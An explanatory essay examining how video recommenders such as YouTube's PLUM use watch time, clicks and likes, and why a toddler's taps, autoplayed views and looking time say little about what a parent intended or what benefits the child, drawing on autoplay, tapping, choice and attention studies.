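# Why toddlers' viewing behavior is a poor measure of a video's value

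## What do video platforms record, and what do they take it to mean?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a much larger stock, such as songs, news stories, products or, on YouTube and TikTok, videos. It works mostly from records of what users did before. A click, a minute watched or a replay becomes an engagement signal once the platform uses it to rank content. Toddlers, meaning children aged one to three, leave such records too, often on a parent's account and sometimes on YouTube Kids, a separate app with a setting for ages four and under. But they can't read titles, so it is an open question whether their records show anything about what the parent wanted them to watch or what is good for them. Answering it requires knowing what platforms record and how they interpret it.

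Most of what video platforms record is implicit feedback, which they infer from viewers' behavior. Explicit feedback is a judgement the viewer gives on purpose, such as a like, a survey answer or a press on "not interested". YouTube uses both, and names watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys among its main signals. Explicit feedback is scarce, though. The short-video platform in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) showed a questionnaire on only about 0.5% of video views, because questionnaires interrupt people. To fill the gap, YouTube trained a model on the survey answers it does get to predict how everyone else would have answered.

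### From a view to a ranked list

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent account of how YouTube recommends videos. PLUM is a recommender that YouTube and Google DeepMind built on a large language model, and YouTube uses it for both long videos and Shorts, its feed of short vertical clips.

For each video in a viewer's history, the logged training data can include an identifying code, the channel's name, the time watched, the time since the last watch, and the watch ratio, which is the time watched divided by the video's length. Researchers commonly treat the watch ratio as a measure of interest; *FlexRec* (2026) calls it a "proxy for user interest."

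Engineers then turn the log into a prediction exercise. Given this viewer's history and the present context, which video did the viewer click next? The video that the viewer did click serves as the right answer, or label. Training adjusts the model so as to shrink this quantity:

loss = − Σ r(user, clicked video) × log P(next piece of the video's code | context, history, earlier pieces)

P is the probability the model gives to each piece of the clicked video's code, and the sum runs over the pieces. The factor r, which He and colleagues call a handcrafted reward, makes some clicks count for more than others, and people at YouTube decide which. (To save computation, they apply r when they sample the training examples and then weight the sampled ones equally.) In this formula, only r can reflect a view about what makes one click more valuable than another.

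When someone opens the app, the trained model proposes candidates from billions of videos, and later stages score and order them. PLUM covers only the first step. YouTube tells creators that it scores videos by predicting how likely a given user is to watch and enjoy them, based on whether people chose or ignored each video, whether they stayed, and whether they enjoyed it. The viewer's reactions to the resulting list go into the log, and the cycle quickly repeats. The version of PLUM in He and colleagues' live test trains on roughly 250 million examples a day.

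Small differences in watch time can change what a platform recommends. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) used automated sessions that either skipped each Short after three seconds or watched for a time that depended on its topic, with Russia and China as the topics. Differences of 3 to 60 seconds produced large and lasting shifts in the recommendations. The recommendations stayed only loosely relevant throughout, and trending videos may have confounded the comparison. Still, the feed shifted in response to scripts that had no interest in either country.

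YouTube publishes less about the children's app, but its recommendations also draw on the child's watch history and searches. An algorithm selects the videos without human review, and YouTube tells parents that the app "gets better with every video watched."

### Why this is reasonable for adults

That sentence is true only if watching a video is evidence of wanting it. In a 2021 post about its recommender, YouTube applied this reasoning to clicks: "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch." Economists call the general idea revealed preference. People tend to choose, and stay with, what they value, so one can infer their values from their choices.

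Treating watch time as a sign of value is a fair working assumption for adults. An adult can read the title, can easily switch to many other videos, gives up time by staying, and knows how to stop watching. Twenty minutes of viewing is therefore some evidence that the adult values the video.

A proxy is a quantity that a system measures and optimizes as a substitute for its target, which is what one wants more of. Clicks, minutes watched and watch ratios are proxies. YouTube says its targets are helping each viewer find videos they want to watch and maximizing "long-term viewer satisfaction".

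Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. YouTube's early recommender, for example, relied heavily on clicks. According to YouTube, the company had noticed by 2011 that a click doesn't mean anyone watched. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon footage might click on a promising thumbnail, find a man in his bedroom talking about the match, and keep trying other videos, adding a click each time. Ranking by clicks therefore lifts videos with misleading thumbnails along with good ones, and gives uploaders a reason to make more misleading thumbnails.

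YouTube added watch time in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%. The motive may not have been purely the viewer's good, since *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the change coincided with YouTube's efforts to make its advertising business work at scale. Watch time also has faults. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that it depends on the video's length, and the engineer who wrote YouTube's post admits to staying up late watching random videos. So YouTube added surveys and began to count only videos that viewers rate four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

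Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes moving beyond likes and watch time to in-feed surveys. By the company's own figures, which Social Media Today reported, recommendations matched users' true interests only 48.3% of the time before the change and more than 70% after it. A company's account of its own improvement is not strong evidence, but the figures suggest that likes and watch time are a loose proxy for interest even among competent adult viewers.

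Viewing behavior is also hard to avoid as a measure of satisfaction. *MTRec* (2025) starts from the sensible point that a click does not show satisfaction, and corrects an industrial recommender accordingly. It then reports a rise of about 7% in average viewing time as its evidence of success.

### Three things a toddler's signal might track

With an adult viewer, the person who clicks, the person who wanted something and the person who lives with the result are the same, so a platform can speak of "what the viewer wants" without saying which of the three it means. With a toddler, they are not all the same person, and the phrase could refer to any of the three.

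A signal might track what the child likes at that moment, what the parent wanted the child to watch, for how long and why, or the child's welfare, which covers learning, emotional state, sleep and development. These can differ. A two-year-old may adore a video of hands unwrapping chocolate eggs, while her mother may have wanted fifteen minutes to shower and had no preference about the video. A slow picture-book reading might do the child more good but hold her attention for only ninety seconds.

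*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) says that recommenders serve users, the people who make the content, the platform, and people who don't use the system at all. A parent who puts on a video for a toddler while she showers doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. She holds the account and has the clearest wishes of anyone involved, but she isn't watching the video.

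The claim under test is that a toddler's engagement signals provide almost no evidence about parental intent or child welfare. A replay could be decent evidence that a child enjoys a song and still be worthless as evidence of intent or welfare, so showing that toddlers have real favorites would not refute the claim.

Goodhart's law usually describes a proxy that tracks its target fairly well until someone optimizes it, but toddlers' viewing behavior may have tracked two of the three targets poorly from the start.

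### An invented session

The following session is invented, but the product settings in it are real. At half past five, a father opens YouTube on a tablet, using his own account. Autoplay is on, so when one video ends, another starts unless someone intervenes. He picks a six-minute counting song for his two-year-old daughter and goes to cook, intending her to see that song and perhaps one more. Autoplay starts nine more videos of about the same length. She taps the screen twice. An hour later he comes back and shuts the cover.

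| In the room | In the log |
|---|---|
| The father picks a counting song and leaves | Video 1: one click, watched to the end |
| Autoplay starts nine more videos | Videos 2 to 10: nine views, each watched to the end |
| The child's palm lands on the thumbs-up during video 4 | One like |
| She plays with blocks, her back to the screen, through videos 5 and 6 | Two full views, the same as the others |
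| She taps the picture during video 7; the controls appear and fade | At most a trace of activity |
| Video 8 frightens her and she cries | One full view |

Nothing in the product would have cut this short. According to YouTube's *Autoplay videos*, autoplay stops after 30 minutes without activity on a mobile network, but only after four hours on Wi-Fi. As of March 2025, it was on by default for users 18 or over, and the account is the father's. YouTube Kids would have been somewhat better, since autoplay is off by default there, although a child can turn it on unless a parent has disabled it.

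YouTube's checks on its statistics would not have helped either. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* explains that the company wants views from "actual humans and not computer programs" and discards low-quality playbacks, such as one video running on several devices at once. The daughter is human, so all ten views count, although she chose none of them. Her father chose one, and the software selected the other nine.

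A like is explicit feedback, which platforms trust more than implicit feedback because people give it on purpose. Here, though, a toddler's palm hit the button. The distinction between implicit and explicit feedback depends on the viewer knowing what the button means.

How a system like PLUM would use this session depends partly on which videos count as training labels. In the PLUM paper, He and colleagues define labels as clicked videos, and on a strict reading only the father's counting song qualifies. For their study of how the model scales with size, however, they used the next video watched and thinned the examples by engagement and satisfaction signals, so some of the other nine videos could also qualify. The model also takes past views as input. The history in that study covered about a hundred recent watches, so this one hour could make up a tenth of the father's history.

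He and colleagues train the codes so that videos that often appear together in people's viewing get similar codes. Autoplay put these ten videos together, and YouTube says that the video now playing is its main signal for choosing the next. Unless engineers filter out such sequences, the software's own choices feed back into training as evidence that the videos belong together.

Platforms may well discount views that autoplay started, since they can record how a video began, but YouTube gives no weight for this on the pages where it lists its signals. A discount would also solve only part of the problem. The log would still leave out who was in front of the screen, how old she was, whether she was looking, whether she followed any of it, and whether she could have turned it off. It would also leave out why the father started the song, that he meant her to stop after two, the crying, how she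 slept that night, and what she would otherwise have done with the hour.

### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of the worry is *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017), by the writer and artist James Bridle. Bridle was mostly concerned with the supply of videos from channels that recombined nursery rhymes, toy unboxings and cartoon characters by the thousand, under titles stuffed with search terms. Bridle also attributed the enormous view counts partly to small children watching these videos over and over, some of them learning to type simple searches and others "simply mashing the sidebar to bring up another video."

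The essay came out during Elsagate, a 2017 scandal over videos on YouTube and YouTube Kids that passed as child-friendly but showed familiar characters in violent or sexual scenes. The scandal was named after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. That November, YouTube said it had removed more than 150,000 videos.

Five months later, in the TED talk *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube* (2018), Bridle said that most of these viewers are too small to use a website at all and are just "hammering on the screen with their little hands" while autoplay runs on for hours. Viewers that young can't read the keyword-stuffed titles, so the titles are meant for the ranking software.

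Bridle offered this as an observation and did not count taps or run a test; experiments on autoplay and on toddlers' tapping came from other people. The talk also treats the signals in two different ways. It describes them as noise produced by small hands and an endless loop of videos, but it also says surprise-egg videos hook children so thoroughly that they scream when someone takes the screen away, which expresses at least a liking for the videos. These could both be true of the same child, but they would affect a ranking differently. Strong attachment would raise the videos that hook children, whether or not those videos do them any good, while random taps would raise whatever the recommender had already placed under the child's hand.

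## How much of what a toddler watches has the toddler chosen?

The invented session mixed taps, views that autoplay started and videos that nobody watched, but there is no good count of how often each of these happens with real toddlers. The evidence comes from one autoplay experiment with slightly older children, two with adults, and several studies of what small children do when someone hands them a screen or offers them a choice.

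Engagement signals are most informative about what a viewer values when they record a competent choice. A choice is competent if the chooser understands the options, chooses on purpose, and would choose the same way if irrelevant details changed. A toddler's views can fall short of this in several ways, most simply when nobody chose the video.

### When the next video starts by itself

The most direct evidence on autoplay comes from preschoolers (children aged three to five), who are older than toddlers. Hiniker, Heung and colleagues built an app for Android tablets and tested it for three weeks in 24 homes (*Coco's Videos*, 2018). The children's average age was 3.6, and none was under three.

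The app draws its videos from YouTube, but it makes the child plan first. A cartoon character called Coco asks how long the child wants to watch and what the child will do afterwards, with pictures for activities such as reading and playing outside. The child then fills a playlist, and the app grays out any video too long for the time left. When the last video begins, and again one minute before it ends, playback stops until someone taps the screen. At the end, Coco might say that it's time to read and ask whether the child is ready.

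Hiniker and colleagues made three versions, which differed only in this final screen:

- In the neutral version, a button led back to the start, where the child could make another playlist.
- The autoplay version had the same button, but a small player in the corner also began showing videos that YouTube recommended.
- The locked version had no button, and nothing on the screen responded for three minutes.

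Every family had each version for a week, in varying order, and the app switched between them without telling anyone. This design compares each child with herself. Her tastes are unlikely to have changed whenever the app switched versions, so differences between the weeks should mostly be due to the final screen.

The children made 597 playlists, and Hiniker and colleagues analyzed the 411 that reached that screen. Children stayed on the tablet longer after the playlist ended with autoplay than with either other version. It is hard to say how much longer, because the paper gives the difference in logarithms without naming the base. The typical overrun was about 21% longer with autoplay than with the neutral version if the logarithms are natural, and about 55% longer if they are base ten. The comparison only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), so the true difference could be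 small.

The tablets also recorded sound around the end of each playlist. In the 292 usable clips, children answered Coco aloud 40% of the time without autoplay and 16% of the time with it. With autoplay, they were also less likely to stop by themselves or announce what they had planned to do next, and parents had to step in more often. Of the roughly 20 parents who answered a survey afterwards, 71% preferred the version without the extra videos, 29% had no preference, and none preferred autoplay. One parent said autoplay "made it hard to tell her that the videos were done."

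In the neutral version, a child who wanted more videos could get them by pressing the button and making a new playlist. Children sometimes did this, but they spent less extra time on the tablet than when videos started by themselves. So under autoplay, children watched some videos they wouldn't have bothered to ask for. Anyone who measured liking by minutes would have concluded that these children liked videos more in one week than in another, when only the software had changed.

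Even when children added a playlist themselves, their choice wasn't always evidence about the videos. In one recording, Coco announces that it is time to eat, the mother says dinner is half an hour away, and they agree on another playlist. In the log, it would look as if Coco wanted more videos.

The sample was small, mostly white and fairly well off, and the setting differed from ordinary YouTube. The extra videos played in a corner of the screen after warnings that the session was ending, and the children had a plan to return to, which YouTube doesn't give them. It is therefore risky to compare the results with an hour of ordinary autoplay, where the effect could well be larger.

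Hiniker and colleagues note that children begin to plan, set goals and act on them at about three. Autoplay interfered with these abilities in children who had some of them. A two-year-old is less able to plan her viewing or stop a video, so autoplay probably explains at least as much of her viewing as of theirs. But this is an inference from older children, and a two-year-old might also just wander off.

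### Adults follow the default too

Like preschoolers, adults go along with autoplay. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week. Half of them turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days and half left it on. The study measured their viewing from records they requested from Netflix. Compared with leaving autoplay on, turning it off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17.6 minutes, after adjusting for how much each group had watched before. This is a big effect, since the average session before the experiment lasted about 56 minutes.

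The pause between videos grew by only about 24 seconds. Much of the viewing that disappeared had apparently depended on nobody having to start the next video.

These adults may still have wanted to watch. About half of the people who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, often because it was convenient, while about a third planned to leave it off. One liked not having to get out of a comfortable bed. An adult who knows what autoplay does and keeps it on has chosen to use it, even if she doesn't choose the fourth episode. A two-year-old watching on her father's account has chosen neither autoplay nor the episode.

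A larger test gives a rough measure of how many people follow a default. *Does autoplay distort what we watch online?* (2023) is a blog post by staff at Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and gives their own views rather than Ofcom's official position. They had 2,800 adults use a mock-up of a video-sharing site that showed a warning before clips that might be harmful. When people had to click to watch or skip, just under a quarter skipped. In two other versions, the site acted by itself after five seconds if people did nothing. When it would play the clip, 16% skipped, and when it would skip the clip, 48% ended up skipping.

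Suppose that a share d of people go along with whatever happens by default. Everyone else decides as they would have if the site had made them click, and watches with probability p. Then:

share watching with autoplay = d + (1 − d) × p

share watching with autoskip = (1 − d) × p

The gap between the two is d, so d = 84% − 52% = 32%. About a third of these adults therefore followed the default. Among the rest, 52 out of 68, or about 76%, wanted to watch, which agrees with the share who watched when they had to click. The model also implies that two-thirds of the people who skipped under autoskip did so by doing nothing, which is roughly what Ofcom's staff found.

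Autoskip changed behavior much more than autoplay did. The paper's explanation is that a warning fits well with skipping but clashes with playing, which made people stop and think. People remembered the autoplay warning better (61% against 39%), which gives this some support. But the numbers suggest a simpler explanation. Most people wanted to watch anyway, so there were few would-be skippers for autoplay to influence.

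The formula also shows how autoplay hides preferences. If p rose by ten percentage points because the clips got better, viewing under autoplay would rise by only (1 − d) × 10, or about seven points. For a toddler alone with a tablet, d is probably much higher. If it were 95%, for illustration, the same improvement would raise viewing by only half a point, so the log would barely reflect even definite tastes.

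These adults knew they were in a study, and the clips came with warnings, so we can't assume the 32% figure applies in other settings. There is no comparable figure here for toddlers.

### Views with nobody watching

The calculation above assumes that someone is watching whenever a video plays. As *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* acknowledges, viewing records can't show whether the person was watching, had left the room or had fallen asleep. Several participants said they used Netflix as background noise, for example while crocheting or playing games. One put on *Pup Academy* for the dog, and some used Netflix to fall asleep.

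The paper still treats minutes played as a reasonable proxy for viewing, because the error should be similar for people with and without autoplay. That is a fair defense when comparing two randomly assigned groups. It works less well for ranking videos, because people leave some videos running unattended far more than others. A two-hour compilation of lullabies will get many more minutes from sleeping listeners than a short video that somebody has to start by hand.

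A video can play without a toddler watching it, even when she is awake and in the room, as happened with the girl playing with blocks. Whether a child chose the video is a separate question from what makes her look at the screen and for how long.

### What a two-year-old means by a tap

A tap at least requires the child to do something. *U Can Touch This*, a paper about using tablets to study children's thinking, cites a finding that two-year-olds can tap and drag, and that three-year-olds can also rotate and flick. It is harder to know whether they tap because they want what the tap will bring up.

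Russo-Johnson, Troseth and colleagues (2017), in *All Tapped Out*, counted how often children tapped when they had been told not to. The children, 30 two-year-olds and 47 older preschoolers, played a word game on an iPad. A recorded voice asked them not to tap until it had stopped talking, then taught them names for unfamiliar objects, such as "fep". Tapping early didn't advance the game, because the app wouldn't move on until the voice had finished.

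| Age group | Average taps while the voice was speaking |
|---|---|
| Two-year-olds (30 children) | 19.2 |
| Four-year-olds (22 children) | 6.1 |
| Five-year-olds (25 children) | 2.8 |

The two-year-olds tapped anywhere from 0 to 63 times, and much of this variation seems to have come from differences in self-control. Before the game, Russo-Johnson and colleagues put a cracker under a clear cup and asked each child to wait for a bell before taking it, repeating the test five times. Children who waited every time later tapped an average of 12.1 times during the instructions, compared with 27.5 times for the others. Between the word lessons, the children played a game in which tapping released butterflies. The two groups tapped about equally in that game, which suggests that they enjoyed tapping equally but differed in their ability to hold back.

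Russo-Johnson and colleagues call tapping a prepotent response, meaning one so dominant that it takes effort to suppress. On a screen full of thumbnails, many such taps would open a video. A platform that counted them as interest would partly be measuring impulse control, and would rate the most impulsive children as the most interested. It would also rate boys as more interested than girls, since the two-year-old boys in the study tapped an average of 26.5 times during the instructions and the girls 9.8.

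Other psychologists use touches in this way. In *Development of directed global inhibition, competitive inhibition and behavioural inhibition*, an experimenter shows an infant a bright frog on a tablet, says not to touch it, and leaves the tablet within reach. The study uses the time until the first touch to measure the infant's inhibition, not how much the infant likes the frog.

In the word game, the app showed two objects and asked the child to touch the named one. Two-year-olds averaged 2.33 correct answers out of four, when guessing would give two. They did well on the first word but no better than chance after that. Russo-Johnson and colleagues suspect that the butterfly game, which rewarded tapping for its own sake, made it harder for the children to tap thoughtfully.

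But toddlers' taps aren't entirely random. In a second experiment with new children, Russo-Johnson and colleagues removed the butterfly game and counted a word as learned only if the child picked the right object twice, with the objects in new places the second time. Two-year-olds met this standard for an average of 2.22 words out of four. Tapping at random each time would average one. A child who preferred one object in each pair and picked it both times would get about two, so the score may not show much word learning. It does show that two-year-olds can touch the same object twice on purpose, or nearly so.

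*Toddlers Using Tablets* also tested whether two- and three-year-olds could use a tablet purposefully. The children used a shape puzzle and a storybook app, and according to the subtitle, they "engage, play, and learn." However, they had a supportive adult with them, and a shape puzzle gives a child a much clearer goal than a row of video thumbnails does.

The two-touch rule is a sensible precaution with children this young. A recommender could apply a similar rule, such as requiring a child to select the same video repeatedly from different places on the screen, so that opening it once would not be enough.

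### Asking the child

A parent who doesn't trust taps might ask the child instead, but this has its own problems. In *Cake or broccoli?*, Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019) tested 24 children aged roughly 21 to 27 months. An experimenter introduced a cartoon bear and asked the child to make a series of decisions for it, such as whether it should take a lunchbox or a backpack to school. The experimenter then repeated the questions about a different bear, with the options in the opposite order.

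When the children answered aloud, they chose the last-named option 85.2% of the time, and 22 of the 24 chose it more often than chance would predict. Since the order was reversed the second time, a child who always wanted the same item would have named the last option exactly half the time. The 85.2% rate means that the children switched items in roughly 70% or more of the pairs where they answered both versions aloud, so their spoken answers depended mostly on the order of the options.

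Simple echoing does not fully explain the bias, which held even when the options came in the middle of the question. Sumner and colleagues suggest that the last option is the one still available in a small child's working memory. In a further experiment, three- and four-year-olds choosing made-up names for toys showed a stronger bias when the names were longer, which is consistent with this explanation. But the children's scores on a separate memory task did not predict the bias, which fits it less well.

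Outside the laboratory, Sumner and colleagues found 534 either-or questions in transcripts of adults talking with children, and two-year-olds again favored the second option. By about age three, the preference had disappeared. A few months can therefore greatly change what a child's answer means, though the made-up names brought the bias back in older children.

The 85% figure should not be applied to taps. If a child didn't answer aloud, the experimenter held up the two stickers and repeated the question. Children who then pointed chose the last-named option only 51.6% of the time, which is about chance, so the order of the words didn't sway them. We can't tell from this whether they were pointing at what they wanted or at random, but the strongest evidence of order effects in toddlers therefore concerns speech. That evidence is relevant when a father asks "the train one or the song one?"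 and types in the reply, and perhaps when a child uses voice search.

The order in which a screen presents videos may also affect what children choose. In the Coco app, 53% of the videos that children put in their playlists came from the tab that opened first, which listed what they had watched recently. The children may have preferred familiar videos, or they may have picked from whatever was in front of them. Because the app always opened on the same tab, the figure can't separate the two explanations. The same problem applies to viewing data from a platform that puts familiar videos at the top of the screen.

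### When the choice comes before the liking

Psychologists have long suspected that people come to like what they have chosen and dislike what they passed over, which makes it harder to infer preferences from choices. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* tested for this effect in seven experiments with 189 infants too young to talk, and found that passing something over can lower its appeal even at that age.

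Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) found a similar pattern in children and monkeys. The pattern did not appear when the experimenters gave them no choice between the first two items. Without that comparison, a skeptic could say that the choice merely revealed a slight existing preference. Egan and colleagues conclude that choosing itself creates preferences.

Suppose a toddler likes two videos equally and picks one, perhaps because its thumbnail is nearer her hand. She may then come to prefer it. If she picks it again the next day, that choice is better evidence that she likes the video than the first was, but her preference is partly a result of where the thumbnail was. The recommender controls where thumbnails appear, so it may have helped create some of the preferences it detects.

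It is unclear how far this applies to accidental taps. Egan and colleagues' result suggests that a video started by autoplay should get no such boost, because the child chose nothing. But a blind choice might be enough. Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues (2022) note that adults adjust their preferences to match their choices even when they couldn't see the options and so can't have preferred one beforehand. An accidental tap is still less of a choice than that, so this is weak evidence that taps have the same effect.

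Economists have a more demanding test of whether choices reflect settled preferences. If someone picks A when she could have had B, and B when she could have had C, she shouldn't then pick C when she could have had A for less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such loops. An observer can describe her as trying to get the most of something if her choices pass, but if they keep failing, there is no stable preference to work out.

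In *Garp for kids*, Berry, Harbaugh and Krause gave this test to 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and college students. Even the 7-year-olds chose far more consistently than they would have at random. The 11-year-olds were more consistent still, and the students were no more consistent than the 11-year-olds. In the published version, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry point out that the result matters for paternalism, since one argument for overruling children is that they can't choose rationally.

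So consistency comes earlier than one might think. But the youngest children in this test were about five years older than a two-year-old, so it doesn't show how a toddler would do. Most of a toddler's viewing history couldn't be tested this way, because the test requires a record of what else the person could have chosen, and an autoplayed video comes with no alternatives. Even a toddler who passed might not be choosing well, since a child can consistently want sweets for dinner.

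### The case for letting children be in charge

In The Atlantic's *The Algorithm That Makes Preschoolers Obsessed With YouTube* (2017), Adrienne LaFrance reports that several developmental psychologists attribute YouTube's appeal to a desire for autonomy. Small children have little say over their lives, and an app that lets them tap from one video to the next gives them some. LaFrance writes that children select the videos themselves, "right down to the second they lose interest," and she calls the app "a giant reflection of what kids want."

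The psychologists she interviewed give reasons to take this seriously. Georgene Troseth, who worked on *All Tapped Out*, says that many toddlers develop extremely intense interests at around 18 months. A child who picks trains every time is showing a real preference by any ordinary standard. Heather Kirkorian suggests that children who can choose what to watch will tend to pick things that suit what they are ready to learn. Sandra Calvert, who directs a center on children's media at Georgetown University, says that children often repeat a video in order to understand it. If so, a replay could even be a sign that the video is good for the child.

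Kirkorian herself calls part of this speculative. The evidence comes largely from experiments in which children learned more when they could interact with a screen than when they only watched. In at least one of these, the children just pressed a space bar to continue, which gave them some control but nothing to choose between. The experiments are good evidence that acting helps children learn, but they don't show that children choose well from a menu.

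LaFrance's description also leaves out how much of the choosing the software did. Hiniker and colleagues, writing less than a year later, list YouTube Kids among the services that had autoplay on by default. YouTube has since changed that default in the children's app, which makes the description fairer now than when she wrote it. A tap on a thumbnail in that app is better evidence of choice than a view that autoplay started. Even so, the child picks from what the recommender shows, and LaFrance acknowledges that the child may tap a thumbnail only because the character on it is familiar.

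The best support for the autonomy view comes from recordings of preschoolers using the Coco app. When asked to make a plan, many of them made one and kept to it. One boy told to do "something else" said that he wasn't going to watch any more, asked his mother for music and danced. When another mother jokingly suggested cleaning the living room, her child replied, "No, I picked play outside." The children ended 31% of their playlists early, often to change the list and start again. These recordings suggest that the children's choices were meaningful.

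The app did much to make such choices possible by presenting one question at a time, with a limited set of answers, and waiting for a response. Of the videos that weren't already in a child's recent history, 69% came from twelve channels that the researchers had selected for quality, so even the free choices were mostly among videos from sources adults had picked. The children were also three to five years old, the age at which Hiniker and colleagues expect planning to emerge.

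Some children interpreted the buttons in ways the designers hadn't intended. One child finished a playlist at bedtime, realized he had picked the wrong activity to follow it, and explained that he had to go through the whole thing again because Coco hadn't said it was time for bed. A platform would have counted the second session as a sign that he wanted more videos.

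## What holds a toddler's attention to a screen?

A toddler who didn't choose a video can still look away from it. If children look longer at videos that benefit them, watch time might be useful evidence of a video's value, no matter how the video started playing. Psychologists have studied how children look at television since the 1970s, so there is more evidence about looking than about autoplay or tapping.

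Unlike platforms, these researchers film the child and mark when she looks at the screen and when she looks away. But even if watch time measured looking perfectly, its meaning would depend on why the child was looking.

### Two accounts of why children look

One account is that toddlers watch because of salience, meaning that motion, cuts, color, faces or sound draw the eye regardless of what they mean. Each cut or sudden noise triggers a reflex to turn toward it, and a steady supply keeps the child watching. If this is right, looking time mostly measures how lively a video is.

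In 1983, the psychologists Daniel Anderson and Elizabeth Lorch argued that children look at what they can understand. If they are right, the important property is comprehensibility, or how well a viewer of a given age can follow what a video shows and says. Children who stop understanding a program look away, then glance back now and then to check whether it makes sense again.

In the same year, Aletha Huston and John Wright proposed a compromise: salience governs looking at first, and understanding gradually takes over as children mature and gain experience with television, though salience continues to play some part. If they are right, a minute of looking would mean something different at 6 months than at 24 months.

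To tell these accounts apart, researchers need videos that are as lively as ordinary ones but make less sense. In 1981, Anderson, Lorch and two colleagues made such videos from *Sesame Street* by shuffling the shots, playing each line of speech backwards, or replacing the English with Greek. The cuts, movement and sound effects remained, so children should have looked just as much if salience alone held their attention.

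Reviews disagree about part of the 1981 experiment's result. According to Pempek, Kirkorian and colleagues (2010), in *Video Comprehensibility and Attention in Very Young Children*, children aged 2, 3½ and 5 looked less at all the distorted versions. Richards and Cronise (2000), in *Extended Visual Fixation in the Early Preschool Years*, say that only the garbled speech reduced looking, and that shuffled shots held children's attention about as long as normal ones. Anderson worked on both the experiment and the 2010 paper, which is some reason to trust the 2010 account. In both accounts, children looked less when they couldn't understand the words, although the salient features hadn't changed.

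### When understanding begins to matter

Richards and Cronise looked for the age at which this begins. They tested 40 children, ten each at 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. Each child sat on a parent's lap for at least 20 minutes on each of two days. On the first day, the children saw a *Sesame Street* film, *Follow That Bird*. On the second day, they saw moving computer-generated patterns with unrelated sounds, mixed with clips from the film.

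At 24 months, the average look lasted 25.1 seconds on the first day and 11.8 on the second. At 6 months, the averages were 11.3 and 8.3 seconds, and look lengths were distributed similarly on both days. According to the summary in *Meaningful Memory* (Sonne, Kingo and Krøjgaard, 2018), only children 18 months or older looked reliably longer at *Sesame Street* than at the patterns.

The boundary is less sharp than that. At 12 months, the averages were already 19.7 and 11.5 seconds, and one of the two statistics that Richards and Cronise used to describe the distribution differed reliably between the days. During the second session, the children looked at the film clips 85% of the time and at the patterns 66% of the time, averaged over all four ages. Unlike the patterns, the film also had faces, voices and familiar objects. Several two-year-olds named Big Bird or Oscar aloud, but a child can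 recognize Big Bird without following the plot.

Pempek and colleagues removed most of these differences by comparing a program with a distorted copy of itself. They showed *Teletubbies*, a series made for infants and toddlers, to 103 children aged 6, 12, 18 or 24 months. Each child sat on a parent's lap with toys in reach. The child saw ten minutes of the normal program and ten minutes of the same segment with either shuffled shots or backward speech. Half saw the normal version first. Attention fell sharply in the second ten minutes, so the main results come from the first ten, when each child had seen only one version.

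| Age | Average look, normal | Average look, distorted | Time spent looking, normal | Time spent looking, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.2 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 58% | 56% |
| 12 months | 8.2 seconds | 8.0 seconds | 48% | 50% |
| 18 months | 14.6 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 64% | 65% |
| 24 months | 23.1 seconds | 9.5 seconds | 79% | 64% |

The younger children's looks were about equally long whether or not the program made sense. At 18 months, looks at the normal version were over 70% longer, and at 24 months they were more than twice as long. This supports the compromise between the two accounts and suggests that understanding begins to guide attention in the second half of the second year.

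But the total time spent looking did not differ reliably between the versions at any age. The gap at 24 months looks large, though each group had only 13 children. At 18 months, there was no gap. Dividing the averages suggests that the 18-month-olds looked at the normal program about 26 times in ten minutes and at the distorted one about 46 times, for the same total time.

The 18-month-olds looked at scrambled *Teletubbies* for as much total time as the real show, but the length of each look showed that they could tell the two apart. Platforms don't record the length of each look. They record watch time, which is a total, and even a perfectly accurate total of these children's looking would have missed the difference.

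Pempek and colleagues suspect that the seating explains why total looking time didn't differ. A child on a lap, facing a screen across a table, may look about as much as she ever would. In the 1981 experiment, where children could roam a room like a family room, two-year-olds looked at *Sesame Street* only about a third of the time. If the seating is the reason, total looking time is least informative about a video when a child has little else to do, as in a car seat or a high chair.

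In the second ten minutes, two-year-olds who had started with the distorted version gave the normal version only short looks. They may have decided the program wasn't worth watching, or they may have been tired, and we can't tell which from the experiment. In either case, how long they looked at a comprehensible video depended on what had been on before it, and on YouTube the recommender often chooses what comes before.

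Following *Teletubbies* also takes only modest understanding. In a typical sequence, one character kicks a ball, the camera follows it across several shots, and another character kicks it on. To connect these shots, a child only has to follow the ball. Looks of 23 seconds are good evidence that two-year-olds could do something like this, but they don't show that it did them any good.

### Why long looks get longer

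Children glance at a screen many times and stare at it for long periods only a few times. On the first day of Richards and Cronise's study, half of the two-year-olds' looks lasted less than 7.4 seconds, but a few were so long that the average was 25 seconds. The longer a look has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. Anderson and colleagues named this pattern attentional inertia in 1979.

Richards and Cronise found that look lengths closely fit a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Their fitted curve for two-year-olds watching the film has a median of about 8.3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.57 in natural logarithms. If T is the length of a look in seconds, the chance that a look that has lasted t seconds will last another ten is:

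chance of ten more seconds = P(T > t + 10) / P(T > t)

For this curve, the chance is 45% when the look begins, 63% after ten seconds and 77% after thirty. The last figure may be a little high, because the curve predicts somewhat more very long looks than the children made.

Long looks may happen during the best parts of a video, so these numbers alone don't prove that looking strengthens attention. Richards and Cronise also warn that several processes could produce a lognormal distribution.

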